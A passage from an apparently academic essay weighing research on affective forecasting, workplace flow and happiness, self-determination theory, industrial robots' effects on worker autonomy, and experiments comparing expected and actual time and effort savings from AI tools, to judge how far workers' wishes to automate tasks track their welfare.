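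They tested this with 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, the students predicted equally strong feelings whether they were asked about their happiness in general or their happiness about an Obama victory. After Obama won, students who rated their general happiness reported weaker feelings than they had predicted, which is the usual impact bias. Those who rated their happiness about the victory came close to their forecasts, and Obama's supporters were even slightly happier than they had expected. In a follow-up with 200 other students, at least three quarters of those who answered the general question said they had taken it to be about the election.

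Levine and colleagues then combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants in total. The table shows how much people overestimated their feelings, in standardised units where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| What people reported afterwards | Immediately after the event | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Their feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Their feelings about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the figure of 0.80 is clearly different from zero. In *The impact bias is alive and well*, Wilson and Gilbert (2013) accuse Levine and colleagues of leaving out contrary studies and miscoding some of those they included. When Wilson and Gilbert recoded the studies, the figure for feelings about an event immediately afterwards rose from about zero to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

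Researchers disagree partly about how long after an event a measurement counts as delayed. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, asked people how bad they would feel after reading an article about a child's death. The average forecast was 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who had just read the article reported 4.33, which was not reliably different, but those who then watched a neutral video for two minutes reported 2.93. People predicted the initial feeling fairly well, but it faded so quickly that a study that waits even two minutes will find a large bias.

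Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will change their overall mood. In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) found the same among 643 students who received exam grades and 706 US citizens after the 2016 election. People were better at predicting how strongly they would feel about the event than how often they would feel that way or how their mood would change. The overestimate for mood grew over time.

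For automation, overall mood seems to matter more than how people feel when they think about the change. A clerk may know exactly how pleased they will be whenever they remember that they no longer have to answer payslip questions, but after a month they will hardly ever remember. Levine and colleagues make a good case that people know themselves better than the older studies suggested, but they give little reason to treat a strong wish as a sign of a large gain in welfare.

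People's wishes to automate tedious tasks may be more reliable than their predictions about how an election will affect them. Most of this research concerns single events, which stop affecting people partly because they stop thinking about them. Workers have to think about a tedious task every time they do it. Removing an unpleasant hour from each day could therefore keep helping them even after they stop noticing the improvement.

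### Getting the order right

A worker who misjudges the size of every effect can still rank them correctly. In the earlier example with four tasks, automation changed welfare by +3, −2, +1 and −4. If the worker expects each effect to be twice as large, the forecasts are +6, −4, +2 and −8, and an employer who follows them still picks A and C, the best pair. Uneven exaggeration is worse because it can change the ranking. If the worker judges A correctly but expects +5 from C, an employer who can automate only one task will choose C, which improves welfare by two points less than A.

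For ranking tasks, getting the order right (relative accuracy) matters more than getting the amounts right (absolute accuracy). The amounts still matter for deciding whether automation is worth its price, and exaggerated hopes may themselves do harm. Bertoni and Corazzini (2018), in *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being*, followed 13,431 Germans who had predicted their life satisfaction five years ahead. Those who fell short of their prediction were less satisfied afterwards, while those who exceeded it were no more satisfied than expected. The researchers caution that lasting bad luck could explain the first result.

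Mathieu and Gosling looked at relative accuracy by reanalysing the raw data of 16 studies with 1,074 people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* summarises their finding that people who expect to feel worse than others tend to do so, even when everyone overestimates. The average correlation between forecasts and later feelings was 0.28, which is positive but weak. If both follow a bell curve, the chance that two people are in the right order is

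$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.28)}{\pi} \approx 0.59$$

compared with 0.50 for guessing.

Levine and colleagues report a much higher correlation, 0.89, between the feelings students predicted they would have about Obama's victory and the feelings they reported. But that figure combines Obama's supporters with McCain's, so anyone who knew which candidate a student preferred could have predicted much of the difference in students' feelings.

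These correlations are also hard to apply to automation because they measure how well predictions rank people, not tasks. Gosling's example is a clinic that wants to know which patients will take a positive HIV test hardest, so that it can prepare them. An employer with ten licences for an AI tool could use the same kind of accuracy to decide who should get one. To choose which of one clerk's tasks to automate, the employer needs the clerk to rank those tasks correctly, and a person could do that well even if they use the rating scale very differently from their colleagues.

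In *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* (Christophe and Hansenne, 2021), 295 participants each chose a different event from their own lives, such as signing for a new home or having dinner with a mother-in-law. Their forecasts four weeks ahead correlated with their feelings on the day, but were slightly too low on average (6.99 against 7.49 on a ten-point scale). Using events from people's own lives brings the study a little closer to testing whether they rank their own activities correctly, but it can't show this either, because each person predicted only one event.

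Familiarity helps less than one might hope. Villinger, Wahl and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, asked 73 adults how much they expected to enjoy their meals over the next two weeks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants then rated 2,898 meals and snacks on a phone as they finished eating. On average the forecasts were almost exactly right, at 79.9 against an actual 80.8. Individuals did worse, and the forecasts missed the enjoyment of particular meals by an average of 15.8 points. Some of that is unavoidable, since one forecast can't match both a good dinner and a bad sandwich. But the published standard deviations of the forecasts (15.90), of people's average enjoyment (11.65) and of the difference between them (16.65) imply a correlation of

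$$\frac{15.90^2 + 11.65^2 - 16.65^2}{2 \times 15.90 \times 11.65} \approx 0.30$$

Even for something people had done several times a day all their lives, their predictions of who would enjoy it more were only slightly more accurate than predictions about rarer events in other studies.

People predict their feelings much better when the alternatives are very different. In a study by Robinson and Clore that Wilson and Gilbert describe, people read descriptions of pictures and correctly predicted that a snarling wolf would frighten them more than a kissing couple. The students who compared houses had a harder task, because the houses differed little in what mattered. The difference between a person's ratings of 1 and 5 therefore seems more trustworthy than the difference between their 3 and 4.

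### What people feel while they work

Researchers can also compare forecasts with the feelings people record during ordinary activities. The best-known study of this kind about work is by the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who introduced the idea of flow, a state of deep absorption in an activity. Flow tends to occur when a task is challenging but within the person's skill. People may experience it while performing surgery, climbing or debugging a program.

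*Optimal Experience in Work and Leisure* (Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre, 1989) followed 78 adult workers for a week using experience sampling, which prompts people at random moments to report what they are doing and how they feel. The study counted a moment as flow when the person rated both the challenge and their own skill above their personal average for the week. By far the most flow occurred at work. Csikszentmihalyi's book *Flow* (1990) reports flow in 54% of moments at work and 18% of moments in leisure. In both settings, people in flow felt better on most measures, such as concentration and creativity.

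Yet the workers were more motivated in leisure than at work, regardless of the quality of the experience. They often wished they were doing something else during hours that scored well on other measures. Csikszentmihalyi thinks this is because people judge work by the common belief that it is a burden and give too little attention to how it feels. If he is right, people could be badly mistaken when they wish to be rid of a demanding task.

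A much larger study, Bryson and MacKerron's *Are You Happy While You Work?* (2017), gives a less favorable picture of work. It used more than a million responses from tens of thousands of people in Britain who had installed the Mappiness app, which prompted them at random moments to rate how happy they felt and to say what they were doing, where and with whom. Bryson and MacKerron compared each person's responses with that person's other responses and ranked 40 activities by how happy people were during them. Paid work came second to last, just above being ill in bed.

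Both results can be true, because flow and happiness are different things. Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre define flow by challenge and skill, and jobs offer more challenge than an evening of television, which helps explain why most flow occurs at work. A person can concentrate hard and feel capable without feeling cheerful. The averages also combine very different hours. Someone might have two absorbing hours at work and six dull or tense ones, and so experience more flow than at home but be less happy on average.

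The studies even agree on one point. Relaxation, like motivation, depended more in the 1989 study on whether people were at work than on whether they were in flow. So when workers wish they were elsewhere, they may be responding to a real cost and not just to a prejudice against work. They might reasonably care more about feeling relaxed than about feeling challenged, or simply want to be free to choose what they do. (The next section takes up the need for autonomy.)

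Neither study shows which tasks a worker should hand over, because both compare working with not working, and a worker who loses one task usually gets another. Bryson and MacKerron did find that people's happiness at work varied with where they were, who was with them and what else they were doing, so it is risky to infer from paid work's low rank that removing any part of it would make people happier. Automating dull tasks could raise both flow and happiness, but automating absorbing ones could make the working day worse even as it became easier.

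### Handing over too little

The errors so far mostly suggest that people expect too much from automation, but in one well-studied case they seem to ask for too little. For *Buying Time Promotes Happiness* (2017), Whillans, Dunn and colleagues surveyed 6,271 people in the United States, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands, and asked whether they paid others to do daily tasks they disliked, such as cleaning or cooking. About 28% did, spending an average of $148 a month. They were more satisfied with their lives than people who spent nothing, and differences in income did not explain the gap.

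Satisfied people might be more willing to hire a cleaner, so the researchers also ran a field experiment with 60 working adults in Vancouver. On one weekend, each participant got $40 to spend on something that would save them time, and on another, $40 to spend on a material purchase. They reported better moods and less time pressure on the day they bought time. But when the researchers asked 98 other working adults how they would spend an extra $40, only 2% mentioned saving time. Lack of money can't be the whole reason, because almost half of the more than 800 Dutch millionaires surveyed spent nothing on outsourcing tasks they disliked.

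This experiment is some of the best evidence that granting a wish to hand over a task can make people happier. But it was small and compared buying time only with buying things. It measured mood on the day of the purchase, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. Participants chose which tasks to hand over and probably picked ones they disliked. The experiment didn't assign anyone to give up a task they enjoyed. Whillans and colleagues suggest that paying others to do too much could make people feel unable to cope with daily life.

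The freed time also belonged to the participants rather than to an employer, so the result applies better to the errands in Wheeler and colleagues' survey than to the job tasks in Shao and colleagues' survey.

### Keeping busy and making things

Even people who control their freed time may not use it well. Hsee, Yang and Wang (2010), in *Idleness Aversion and the Need for Justifiable Busyness*, gave students a 15-minute gap between two questionnaires. The students could hand in the first one nearby and wait, or spend most of the gap walking to a more distant place and back. They got a piece of chocolate either way. About a third walked when both places offered the same chocolate, but more than half did when the places offered different kinds, although neither kind was better overall. Those who walked were happier afterwards than those who waited, even when the researchers decided who would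 walk.

It seems that people like being busy but want a reason for it, even a flimsy one. Work provides such reasons all day. A person who automates a chore and has nothing to do instead may be less happy than they expected, and may not look for a replacement. Still, a 15-minute wait in a laboratory is weak evidence about a free afternoon, and *Thinking About Thinking* (Hatano et al., 2022) found that people enjoyed sitting alone with their thoughts, without a phone or a book, more than they had predicted. Idleness could be less pleasant than a walk but still more pleasant than people expect.

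This conflicts with the findings on buying time less than it might seem to, because the Vancouver participants had jobs and felt short of time, whereas Hsee's students had 15 minutes to fill. Handing over a task probably helps most when a person already has something else they want to do.

People also value things more when they have made them themselves. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) named this after the company whose furniture customers assemble at home. In one experiment, some participants assembled a plain storage box, while others inspected one that was already assembled. The builders then bid an average of 78 cents for their box, and the others bid 48 cents. In another experiment, people who had folded paper cranes or frogs bid about 23 cents for their own work, almost as much as other people would pay for origami by experts. Other people would pay only 5 cents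 for the participants' origami.

The extra value disappeared when people had to stop before they finished or took apart what they had built. Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017) replicated the effect in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*. In *When and How Does Labour Lead to Love?*, Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018) found it in five- and six-year-olds but not in three- and four-year-olds.

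Effort may raise people's expected happiness partly by making them think better of the result. Jiga-Boy, Toma and Corneille (2014), in *Work More, Then Feel More*, asked 35 students to write an advertising slogan for an energy drink, either as fast as possible or with care. Those who put in more effort thought their slogan was better and expected to be happier if it won a contest. Independent judges saw no difference in quality. The experiment was tiny, but a survey of 139 doctoral students who had submitted papers to journals showed a similar pattern.

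This suggests that an AI could write a report as good as the one its user would have written, but leave the user less pleased with it. How much that matters depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist would count the builders' greater liking for their boxes as a small benefit, but bids of a few cents for a box don't show that anyone's life went better. People also make many things they don't want to be proud of. Few tax preparers, for example, probably care much about having scheduled a client's appointment themselves.

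### Which automation wishes deserve trust

People's wishes about automation are most reliable when they want to be rid of a familiar chore that they dislike while doing it, and the time saved is their own. People are usually right about whether an experience is pleasant, they have done this chore many times, and the Vancouver experiment suggests that acting on such wishes helps. If anything, people have these wishes too rarely. At work, wanting to lose a repetitive clerical task is still fairly good evidence that the task is unpleasant, but weaker evidence that the day will improve without it.

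Wishes to hand over demanding work deserve more suspicion. Some workers in the survey by Shao and colleagues wanted automation because of stress, but a stressful task can also absorb a person and use their skill. A worker who wants to escape such a task when it is hardest may be right that it is stressful but overlook these benefits. It would help to ask workers how they feel during the task and just after finishing it, instead of whether they would rather be doing something else. By the same reasoning, the editors who wanted to keep writing their own text were probably judging well.

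Tasks that involve other people call for similar care. Lench and colleagues cite research in which people underestimated how much they would enjoy talking to a stranger when they had to make a good impression. The clerk who rates payslip questions a 5 may remember the interruptions more easily than the conversations, and so underestimate how much the visits improve the day.

People who refuse to have a task automated can also mispredict their feelings. Someone who says that losing a task would make them miserable for years is probably overestimating how long the misery would last, since people adjust quickly to much worse things. But this doesn't show that automation would benefit them, and they may have reasons to keep the task that have nothing to do with mood.

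Wishes about systems that people have never used are the hardest to judge, because people could either overestimate or underestimate how much they would benefit. A trial would remove much of the guesswork, provided it lasted long enough for the novelty to wear off and workers could have the task back at the end. Most surveys record people's wishes before they have tried the system, when they know the task well but have little knowledge of the alternative.

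## Psychological needs at work: evidence from self-determination theory

The workers whom Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre followed may have wished to be elsewhere simply because they disliked having to be at work. Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, treats that kind of dislike as central. According to the theory, people's well-being depends on satisfying three psychological needs, for autonomy, competence and relatedness, even if they don't particularly want those needs satisfied. If so, a worker who cares little about autonomy would still be worse off for losing it, and an employer couldn't foresee this from the worker's automation ratings.

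### What the needs are

People satisfy the need for autonomy when they act willingly and with a sense of choice. They satisfy the need for competence when they feel able to do what they set out to do, and the need for relatedness when they feel close to people who matter to them. Researchers usually measure need satisfaction by asking people how true statements are of them. *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2014) introduced a questionnaire with 24 statements, four on the satisfaction of each need and four on its frustration. Frustration is more than a lack of satisfaction. Someone in their first week at a new office may not feel close to anyone yet, which is different from feeling that colleagues shut them out.

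| Need | Example for satisfaction | Example for frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake" | "My daily activities feel like a chain of obligations" |
| Competence | "I feel capable at what I do" | "I feel insecure about my abilities" |
| Relatedness | "I feel that the people I care about also care about me" | "I feel excluded from the group I want to belong to" |

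Autonomy in this sense differs from independence. A person who gladly follows a friend's advice acts autonomously, while a person whose boss makes them decide everything alone may not. So handing a task to an AI doesn't in itself reduce anyone's autonomy. The payroll clerk may gain autonomy by choosing to hand the payslip questions to a chatbot, but may lose some if a manager imposes it. An employer who made the clerk keep the task for the sake of autonomy could therefore frustrate the need they meant to protect.

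Deci and Ryan call these needs rather than preferences because they think of them as something like vitamins. People can be short of a vitamin without craving it and still benefit from getting enough. Chen and colleagues give the example of people who avoid close relationships and say they don't need them, but still benefit from feeling connected to others. Some cultural psychologists disagree, and think people learn from their surroundings which of these things to value and benefit mainly, or only, from the ones they have learned to value.

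### Do people benefit from what they don't want?

The two views predict different things, and a simplified version of the test fits in one line:

$$W = a + bS + cD + d\,(S \times D)$$

Here $W$ is a person's well-being, $S$ is how far they have satisfied a need, and $D$ is how much they want to satisfy it, compared with the average person. If people benefit mainly from getting what they want, $d$ should be clearly positive. Self-determination theory predicts that $b$ is positive and $d$ is close to zero.

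In their first study, Chen and colleagues asked 324 Chinese and 359 Belgian students how important each need was to them. They measured well-being by self-esteem and an absence of depressive symptoms. Students who felt more autonomous and more competent had higher well-being (standardised $b$ = 0.36 and 0.41). Relatedness added nothing detectable once the other two needs were in the model. The values of $d$ were 0.01 for autonomy, 0.05 for relatedness and −0.02 for competence, none distinguishable from zero. For competence, the published p-value implies a 95% range of roughly −0.13 to 0.09. Even at the edges of that range, feeling competent would be associated with higher well-being among students who valued competence less than most.

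The second study measured desire instead of importance in 1,051 university students (298 in the United States, 309 in China, 200 in Belgium and 244 in Peru). The students imagined that they could change their lives and rated how much they would like various changes, such as no longer being pressured by other people, from 1 (no desire) to 5 (much desire). The researchers used half the sample to develop the 24 statements and the other half to test the theory. Students whose needs were satisfied reported more life satisfaction and vitality, and those whose needs were frustrated reported more depressive symptoms. These links were similar in all four countries and did not depend on how much the students wanted their needs met.

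This supports the theory, but it is weaker evidence about people who don't care about autonomy. In the first study, the Belgian students rated the importance of autonomy at 4.54 out of 5 on average, so at most 23% of them could have scored 3 or lower, and the true share was probably much smaller. The result for students who don't value autonomy therefore comes mostly from students who value it slightly less than their classmates. The Chinese students' answers about autonomy were also inconsistent from one statement to the next, which makes any difference harder to detect. Other studies of whether the strength of a need matters have had mixed results.

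The second study has a different problem. A student with little desire for more freedom may be indifferent to freedom, or may already have plenty. Chen and colleagues found that students desired change more when their needs were frustrated and less when they were satisfied, so many of the students with low desire were probably content and not indifferent. (With importance it was the other way round, and students who valued a need more also tended to have satisfied it.)

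That side result may matter more for automation than the main one. If desire mostly reflects what people lack, we can learn little from their wishes about what they already have and could lose. The payroll clerk may want the payslip questions gone because the interruptions frustrate the need for autonomy, and give little weight to the contact with colleagues because there is enough of it for now. The students rated their lives as a whole, not particular tasks, so applying the finding to tasks is a guess, but it would explain why someone could know a task well and still misjudge what it does for them.

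### Wanting money and fame

Self-determination theorists distinguish extrinsic goals, such as money, fame and image, from intrinsic ones, such as personal growth, close relationships and contributing to a community. In research from 2010, people who cared relatively more about extrinsic goals were less happy, but they still believed that reaching those goals was a good route to happiness. This is a mistaken affective forecast, and the people most attracted to the goals were also the ones who expected the most happiness from them.

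The same researchers then randomly assigned participants to pursue either three extrinsic goals or three intrinsic ones for four weeks. Participants who reached their intrinsic goals tended to become happier, but those who reached their extrinsic goals did not, even if they cared most about money and image. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey. But four weeks is too short to become rich or famous, so the extrinsic successes may have been too small for participants to notice. The experiment also doesn't show that money is unimportant to people who are short of it.

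This evidence bears on how people plan to use the time that automation saves them. A lawyer might want AI to write letters to clients so that she can bill more hours and make partner sooner. If writing those letters is how she gets to know her clients, she would be trading an intrinsic good for an extrinsic one, and would probably overestimate how much she would gain. The survey by Shao and colleagues can't distinguish her from a lawyer who wants more time for difficult cases, since both could tick "high-value work" as their reason.

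### How strong the links are at work

Hagger and Star (2026), in *Self-Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes*, combined 192 studies with a total of 93,552 participants. They tested a model in which support from managers helps employees satisfy their three needs, which affects their reasons for working, which in turn affect outcomes such as well-being and burnout. The model distinguishes four reasons for working. Enjoying the work itself (intrinsic motivation) and agreeing with its purpose count as autonomous reasons, while working to avoid guilt and working for pay and praise count as controlled.

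The published estimates cover single steps of the chain, but the link between each need and well-being follows from them. For each reason, one multiplies the step from the need to the reason by the step from the reason to well-being, and then adds up the four products. For competence this gives

$$0.323(0.379) + 0.524(0.696) + 0.275(-0.319) + 0.254(-0.024) \approx 0.39$$

The four terms stand for enjoyment, agreement with the purpose, guilt, and pay or praise. The same calculation gives the following figures for the other needs and for burnout.

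| Need satisfied | Link with well-being | Link with burnout |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Competence | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| Relatedness | 0.19 | −0.05 |

Among employees whose other two needs are equally satisfied, someone one standard deviation higher in competence reports well-being about 0.39 standard deviations higher. That link is moderate, and the links with burnout are small. Several links in the model are uncertain. The one from autonomy to agreeing with the purpose of the work, for instance, could be anywhere from about zero to 0.34. The model also assumes that meeting these needs affects well-being only through people's reasons for working, so it omits more direct benefits, such as having pleasant company at lunch.

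None of this shows that satisfying a need causes well-being. All 192 studies are correlational, 157 of them questioned people only once, and almost all relied on employees' own reports of how they were doing. A cheerful person may feel more capable because they are cheerful. A good manager or a well-paid job could improve people's answers about both their needs and their well-being. Hagger and Star say their data don't permit causal conclusions, and they decline to recommend workplace changes based on them. They call for randomised trials in which managers learn to support employees' needs.

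Some of the link between needs and well-being may also come from asking about nearly the same thing twice. One statement Chen and colleagues use to measure frustrated competence is about feeling like a failure because of one's mistakes. A depressed person would probably agree with it whatever was happening at work.

### Robots in European industry

Better evidence would come from studying a change in technology that workers didn't choose and that researchers can measure without asking them. *Robots, meaning, and self-determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2024) comes closer to this by combining records of industrial robots from 2005 onwards with surveys of workers in 2010, 2015 and 2021, covering 14 industries in 20 European countries. The robots mostly weld, paint, pack and move things. For each industry in each country, the researchers calculated how many robots employers had added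 per 10,000 workers over the four years up to the year before each survey. They compared this with the answers that about 26,000 workers gave about their jobs (fewer for some questions).

| Outcome | What the survey asked about | Reported effect of doubling robotisation |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningfulness | Feeling that the work is useful and well done | −0.9% |
| Autonomy | Being able to choose or change the order, methods and speed of tasks | −1.0% |
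| Competence | Having the right skills, solving unforeseen problems, learning new things | −0.7% |
| Relatedness | Help and support from colleagues and managers | −0.3% |

The autonomy questions are narrower than the ones Chen and colleagues use. A worker may be free to choose the order and speed of their tasks and still feel that all of them are obligations. The results for competence and relatedness are less reliable than those for autonomy. The effect on relatedness disappears when the model accounts for events that affected a particular country in a particular year, and the three competence questions don't form a consistent measure.

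The effects are small. Each index has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so a fall of 1% is half a point, or a twentieth of a standard deviation. Nikolova and colleagues calculate that the effects would be larger if the food and drink industry became as robotised as car manufacturing, going from 74 robots per 10,000 workers to 629. Meaningfulness would then fall by 6.8% and autonomy by 7.5%. But this calculation assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the increase in robots, whereas their model measures robotisation on a nearly logarithmic scale, on which every doubling has about the same effect. An increase from 74 to 629 is about three doublings, which on the model's scale would lower each score by about one point, or 2%.

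Cause and effect are hard to separate here too, because an industry might buy robots when it is in trouble, and the trouble itself might make the work feel worse. To get around this, the researchers predicted the number of robots in each industry from how many the same industry had added in the other countries. Car makers' purchases abroad, for example, shouldn't depend on whether car makers at home are having a bad year. The estimated losses were larger with this method. They persisted when the researchers accounted for how easily employers could move an industry's work abroad, and fear of losing one's job didn't seem to explain them.

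However, the main model adjusts for country, year, occupation and education but not for industry, which is a serious gap. It therefore partly compares car factories with schools and building sites, and work in car factories may have offered less autonomy even before the robots came. Looking at other countries doesn't solve this problem, since car makers add many robots nearly everywhere. The study is still stronger evidence than a survey in which the same people report both the technology and its effects, but it doesn't establish that robots reduce autonomy, though that is a plausible interpretation.

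### Who was spared

The effects of robots differed greatly between workers. Almost all of the loss in autonomy, competence and relatedness was among people whose jobs involved repetitive hand or arm movements. Robots had no detectable effect on these needs among other workers. People who used computers at work also avoided losses in all three needs, and highly educated workers lost less autonomy than others. Working with customers or patients did not protect people from these losses.

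Nikolova and colleagues think computer users were spared because they control the machines and don't have to follow them. That may be right, but the survey doesn't show whether anyone worked with a robot. For example, a computer user at a car company may be an accountant who hasn't been on the factory floor for years.

A case study of a hospital pharmacy, which the same paper describes, shows more clearly how one machine can affect people differently. The hospital installed a robot that dispensed drugs. Pharmacists got medicines faster and had more time to advise patients, which they found more interesting. Their assistants had previously selected the medicines and known where everything was. Now they loaded the robot, which told them where to put each item, and they felt less skilled and less free. The technicians had done much the same work as the assistants, but the robot often broke down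 and only they had permission to repair it, so their standing rose. (Some of the assistants knew how to repair it too.)

If asked beforehand whether they wanted a machine to fetch the drugs, all three groups might have said yes, since fetching drugs from shelves sounds like a chore. That rating would have been a good guide for the pharmacists but a bad one for the assistants, because the machine's effect on each group depended on what work the hospital gave them afterwards and who had permission to open the machine.

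### Why surveys of AI users look different

In some surveys from 2025 and 2026, by contrast, workers who use AI more tend to report that their needs are better satisfied. This may not mean that AI is good for people in a way that robots were not, but there is a reason to expect some difference. A robot on a production line often sets the pace for the people around it. Many workers have been able to decide when to open a chatbot and whether to use what it writes, so it is unlikely to have taken away much of their autonomy.

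On this explanation, the effect on autonomy depends on who controls the work, so the contrast between AI and robots could easily disappear. AI software that assigns a warehouse worker's next job and times how long it takes is much more like the robot, as is a chatbot that employees must use because their targets are now set with it in mind. The relationship between robots and autonomy may also reverse. In the robot study's 2021 survey, workers in industries that had added more robots reported more autonomy, not less. They may have learned to make use of the machines. But 54% of the people in that survey had a university-level education, up from about 30% in the earlier ones, so the change may only reflect who answered the telephone survey.

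Another problem with the surveys of AI users is that people choose whether to use AI. Workers with a lot of freedom in their jobs can experiment with new tools, and confident workers may be more willing to try. In both cases, high need satisfaction leads to AI use rather than resulting from it. People who tried AI and felt less competent may have stopped, in which case the surveys count them as light users. An employer who made everyone use AI because of these correlations could be disappointed, since the people who would benefit most may already be using it.

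Finally, one questionnaire usually measures both the AI use and the satisfaction. Someone in a good mood may give generous answers throughout, both to "AI is an important part of how I work" and to "I feel capable at what I do". If mood correlates at 0.4 with each answer, the two answers will correlate at

$$0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$$

even if AI has no effect on how capable anyone feels. With a sample of a thousand people, a correlation of 0.16 would be highly significant. The robot study mostly avoids this, because its count of robots comes from industry records. A log of how often people opened an AI tool would do the same for AI, though it still wouldn't deal with the fact that they chose to open it.

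So the survey results are compatible with AI helping people satisfy their needs, but they would be much the same if AI made no difference. They provide even less evidence about automation wishes, because the questions cover AI use in general. A worker may feel more capable when AI helps with a report but less capable when it writes the whole report.

### Needs as a measure of welfare

If ratings are a doubtful guide to welfare, employers might do better to ask which needs a task satisfies. Whether this works depends partly on whether everyone has the same needs. Chen and colleagues found similar links between need satisfaction and well-being in four very different countries, but all the participants in that comparison were university students. The researchers had also removed four statements that didn't have the same meaning everywhere, including "I feel free to do things my own way", which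 seemed to suggest independence in Chinese. This was a sensible way to make the questionnaire comparable, but it means they compared the countries on a version of autonomy chosen because it had a similar meaning in all of them.

Hagger and Star's results are less uniform. They expected no difference between individualist and collectivist countries, but found that support for people's needs was more strongly linked to good outcomes in the individualist ones. They suggest this may be because those countries are richer and can afford to train managers better. Since the links were positive in both groups, the safest conclusion is that people nearly everywhere do better when they satisfy these needs, though the size of the benefit may vary.

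The evidence is fairly clear that the three needs don't cover everything that matters. In the second study by Chen and colleagues, among students whose psychological needs were equally satisfied, those who were more satisfied with their health were also more satisfied with their lives. The same was true of satisfaction with finances, though the link was weaker. A worker could reasonably want to automate heavy lifting to save their back, even if it is the part of the job they do best.

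More surprisingly, computer users and people without repetitive tasks in the robot study kept their autonomy, competence and relatedness but lost about as much meaningfulness as everyone else. An employer who measured only the three needs would have missed this loss. The study measured meaningfulness with two survey questions, though, and the gap might shrink with better measures of the needs.

Philosophers would also ask whether autonomy, competence and relatedness are good in themselves, as an objective list theorist could hold, or matter only as causes of pleasure, as a hedonist would say. Psychologists usually defend this list of needs by showing that people whose needs are met tend to have more life satisfaction and vitality and less depression. This suggests that those outcomes are the real standard and that meeting the needs is evidence of them. In that case, Hersch's objection to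 Hausman applies here too, and the theory gives no reason to trust a questionnaire about needs over one about happiness when the two disagree.

The theory also gives no way to weigh one need against another. Automating the payslip questions might give the clerk more autonomy and less relatedness, and someone has to decide whether that is a good trade. The figures of 0.23 and 0.19 from the meta-analysis can't serve as weights, because they describe differences between employees and don't show what would happen to one clerk whose day changed. The clerk is probably the best person to judge, and the theory could make that judgement better informed by suggesting what to ask. "Do you want this automated?" mostly brings to mind what is annoying about a task, while "When did you last feel good at your job, and who were you with?" might remind the clerk of the colleague who came by on Tuesday, confused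 about a tax code, and left relieved.

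## Experiments on working with AI: expected savings, motivation and satisfaction

Experimenters can randomly assign people to work with AI or alone, which lets them separate the effects of AI from differences in who chooses to use it. Surveys of AI users can't do this. Most experiments so far have studied tasks that last minutes or hours, which is too short to show whether people's lives improve but long enough to compare what they expect from AI with what they get.

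### Expected and actual savings

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 2,691 US participants on simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. Each kind of task had an easy and a harder version, and people could do even the harder ones alone in under five minutes.

In the second study, 600 people predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take with and without help. For some of them, the helper was another person instead of an AI. Then 1,001 people did four tasks each, either alone or with a chatbot, assigned at random. The effort score averages five ratings from 1 to 7, including mental demand, stress and irritation.

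| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time (seconds) | 99.0 | 43.3 | 55.7 |
| Actual time (seconds) | 93.7 | 86.2 | 7.5 |
| Predicted effort (1–7) | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort (1–7) | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People estimated fairly well how long the tasks would take them alone, but badly misjudged how long they would take with AI. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than they had expected the whole task to take. The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was too small to distinguish from zero, and on the easy tasks people were 10 seconds slower with AI.

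People overestimated how much effort AI would save them, but it did save some. They got only about 13% of the time saving they had predicted but 69% of the effort saving, and AI made 17 of the 24 tasks feel less effortful. Someone who asks a chatbot what day it will be in two days may lose a few seconds but still find the task easier, which is part of what they wanted. A hedonist would probably care more about the reduced effort than the lost time.

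In the first study, 498 people could choose whether to use the chatbot, and they used it on 47% of tasks. The people in the prediction sample had chosen AI for only 33%. That lower figure is closer to a wish than to the prediction Yu and colleagues call it, because they asked people how they would "prefer" to complete the task. So people used AI more often than others like them said they wanted to, possibly because the chatbot sat directly below the answer box. The researchers also counted a single prompt as use, even when the person was only curious or checking an answer.

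Although people misjudged the size of the savings, their stated wishes distinguished fairly well between easy and harder tasks. They preferred AI for 20% of the easy tasks and 46% of the harder ones. AI added 10 seconds to the easy tasks, so it must have saved about 25 seconds on the harder ones to give the overall average saving of 7.5 seconds. Those who chose whether to use AI distinguished less between the two, choosing it for 38% of the easy tasks and 57% of the harder ones. Judged purely by time, stated wishes were therefore a slightly better guide than behaviour, which counts somewhat against the view that what people do reveals what is good for them more reliably than what they say. But two levels of difficulty are a very coarse test, the wishes and choices came from different people, and neither group's answers show whether one person can rank their own tasks.

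In a much smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) did compare what the same people said and did. They watched 20 professionals use an AI agent on a data-analysis task that a software company had set for job applicants. How willing people said they were to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. With 20 people this is weak evidence at most, but it suggests that an employer can't predict much about what someone will do with a particular task from their general attitude to delegation.

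### Experience doesn't always correct the mistake

If people misjudge AI because they haven't used it enough, trying it should help. In their third study, Yu and colleagues had 592 people begin by doing two tasks with AI, doing two alone, or filling in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Starting alone made no detectable difference compared with the questionnaire, so the difference came from the brief use of AI.

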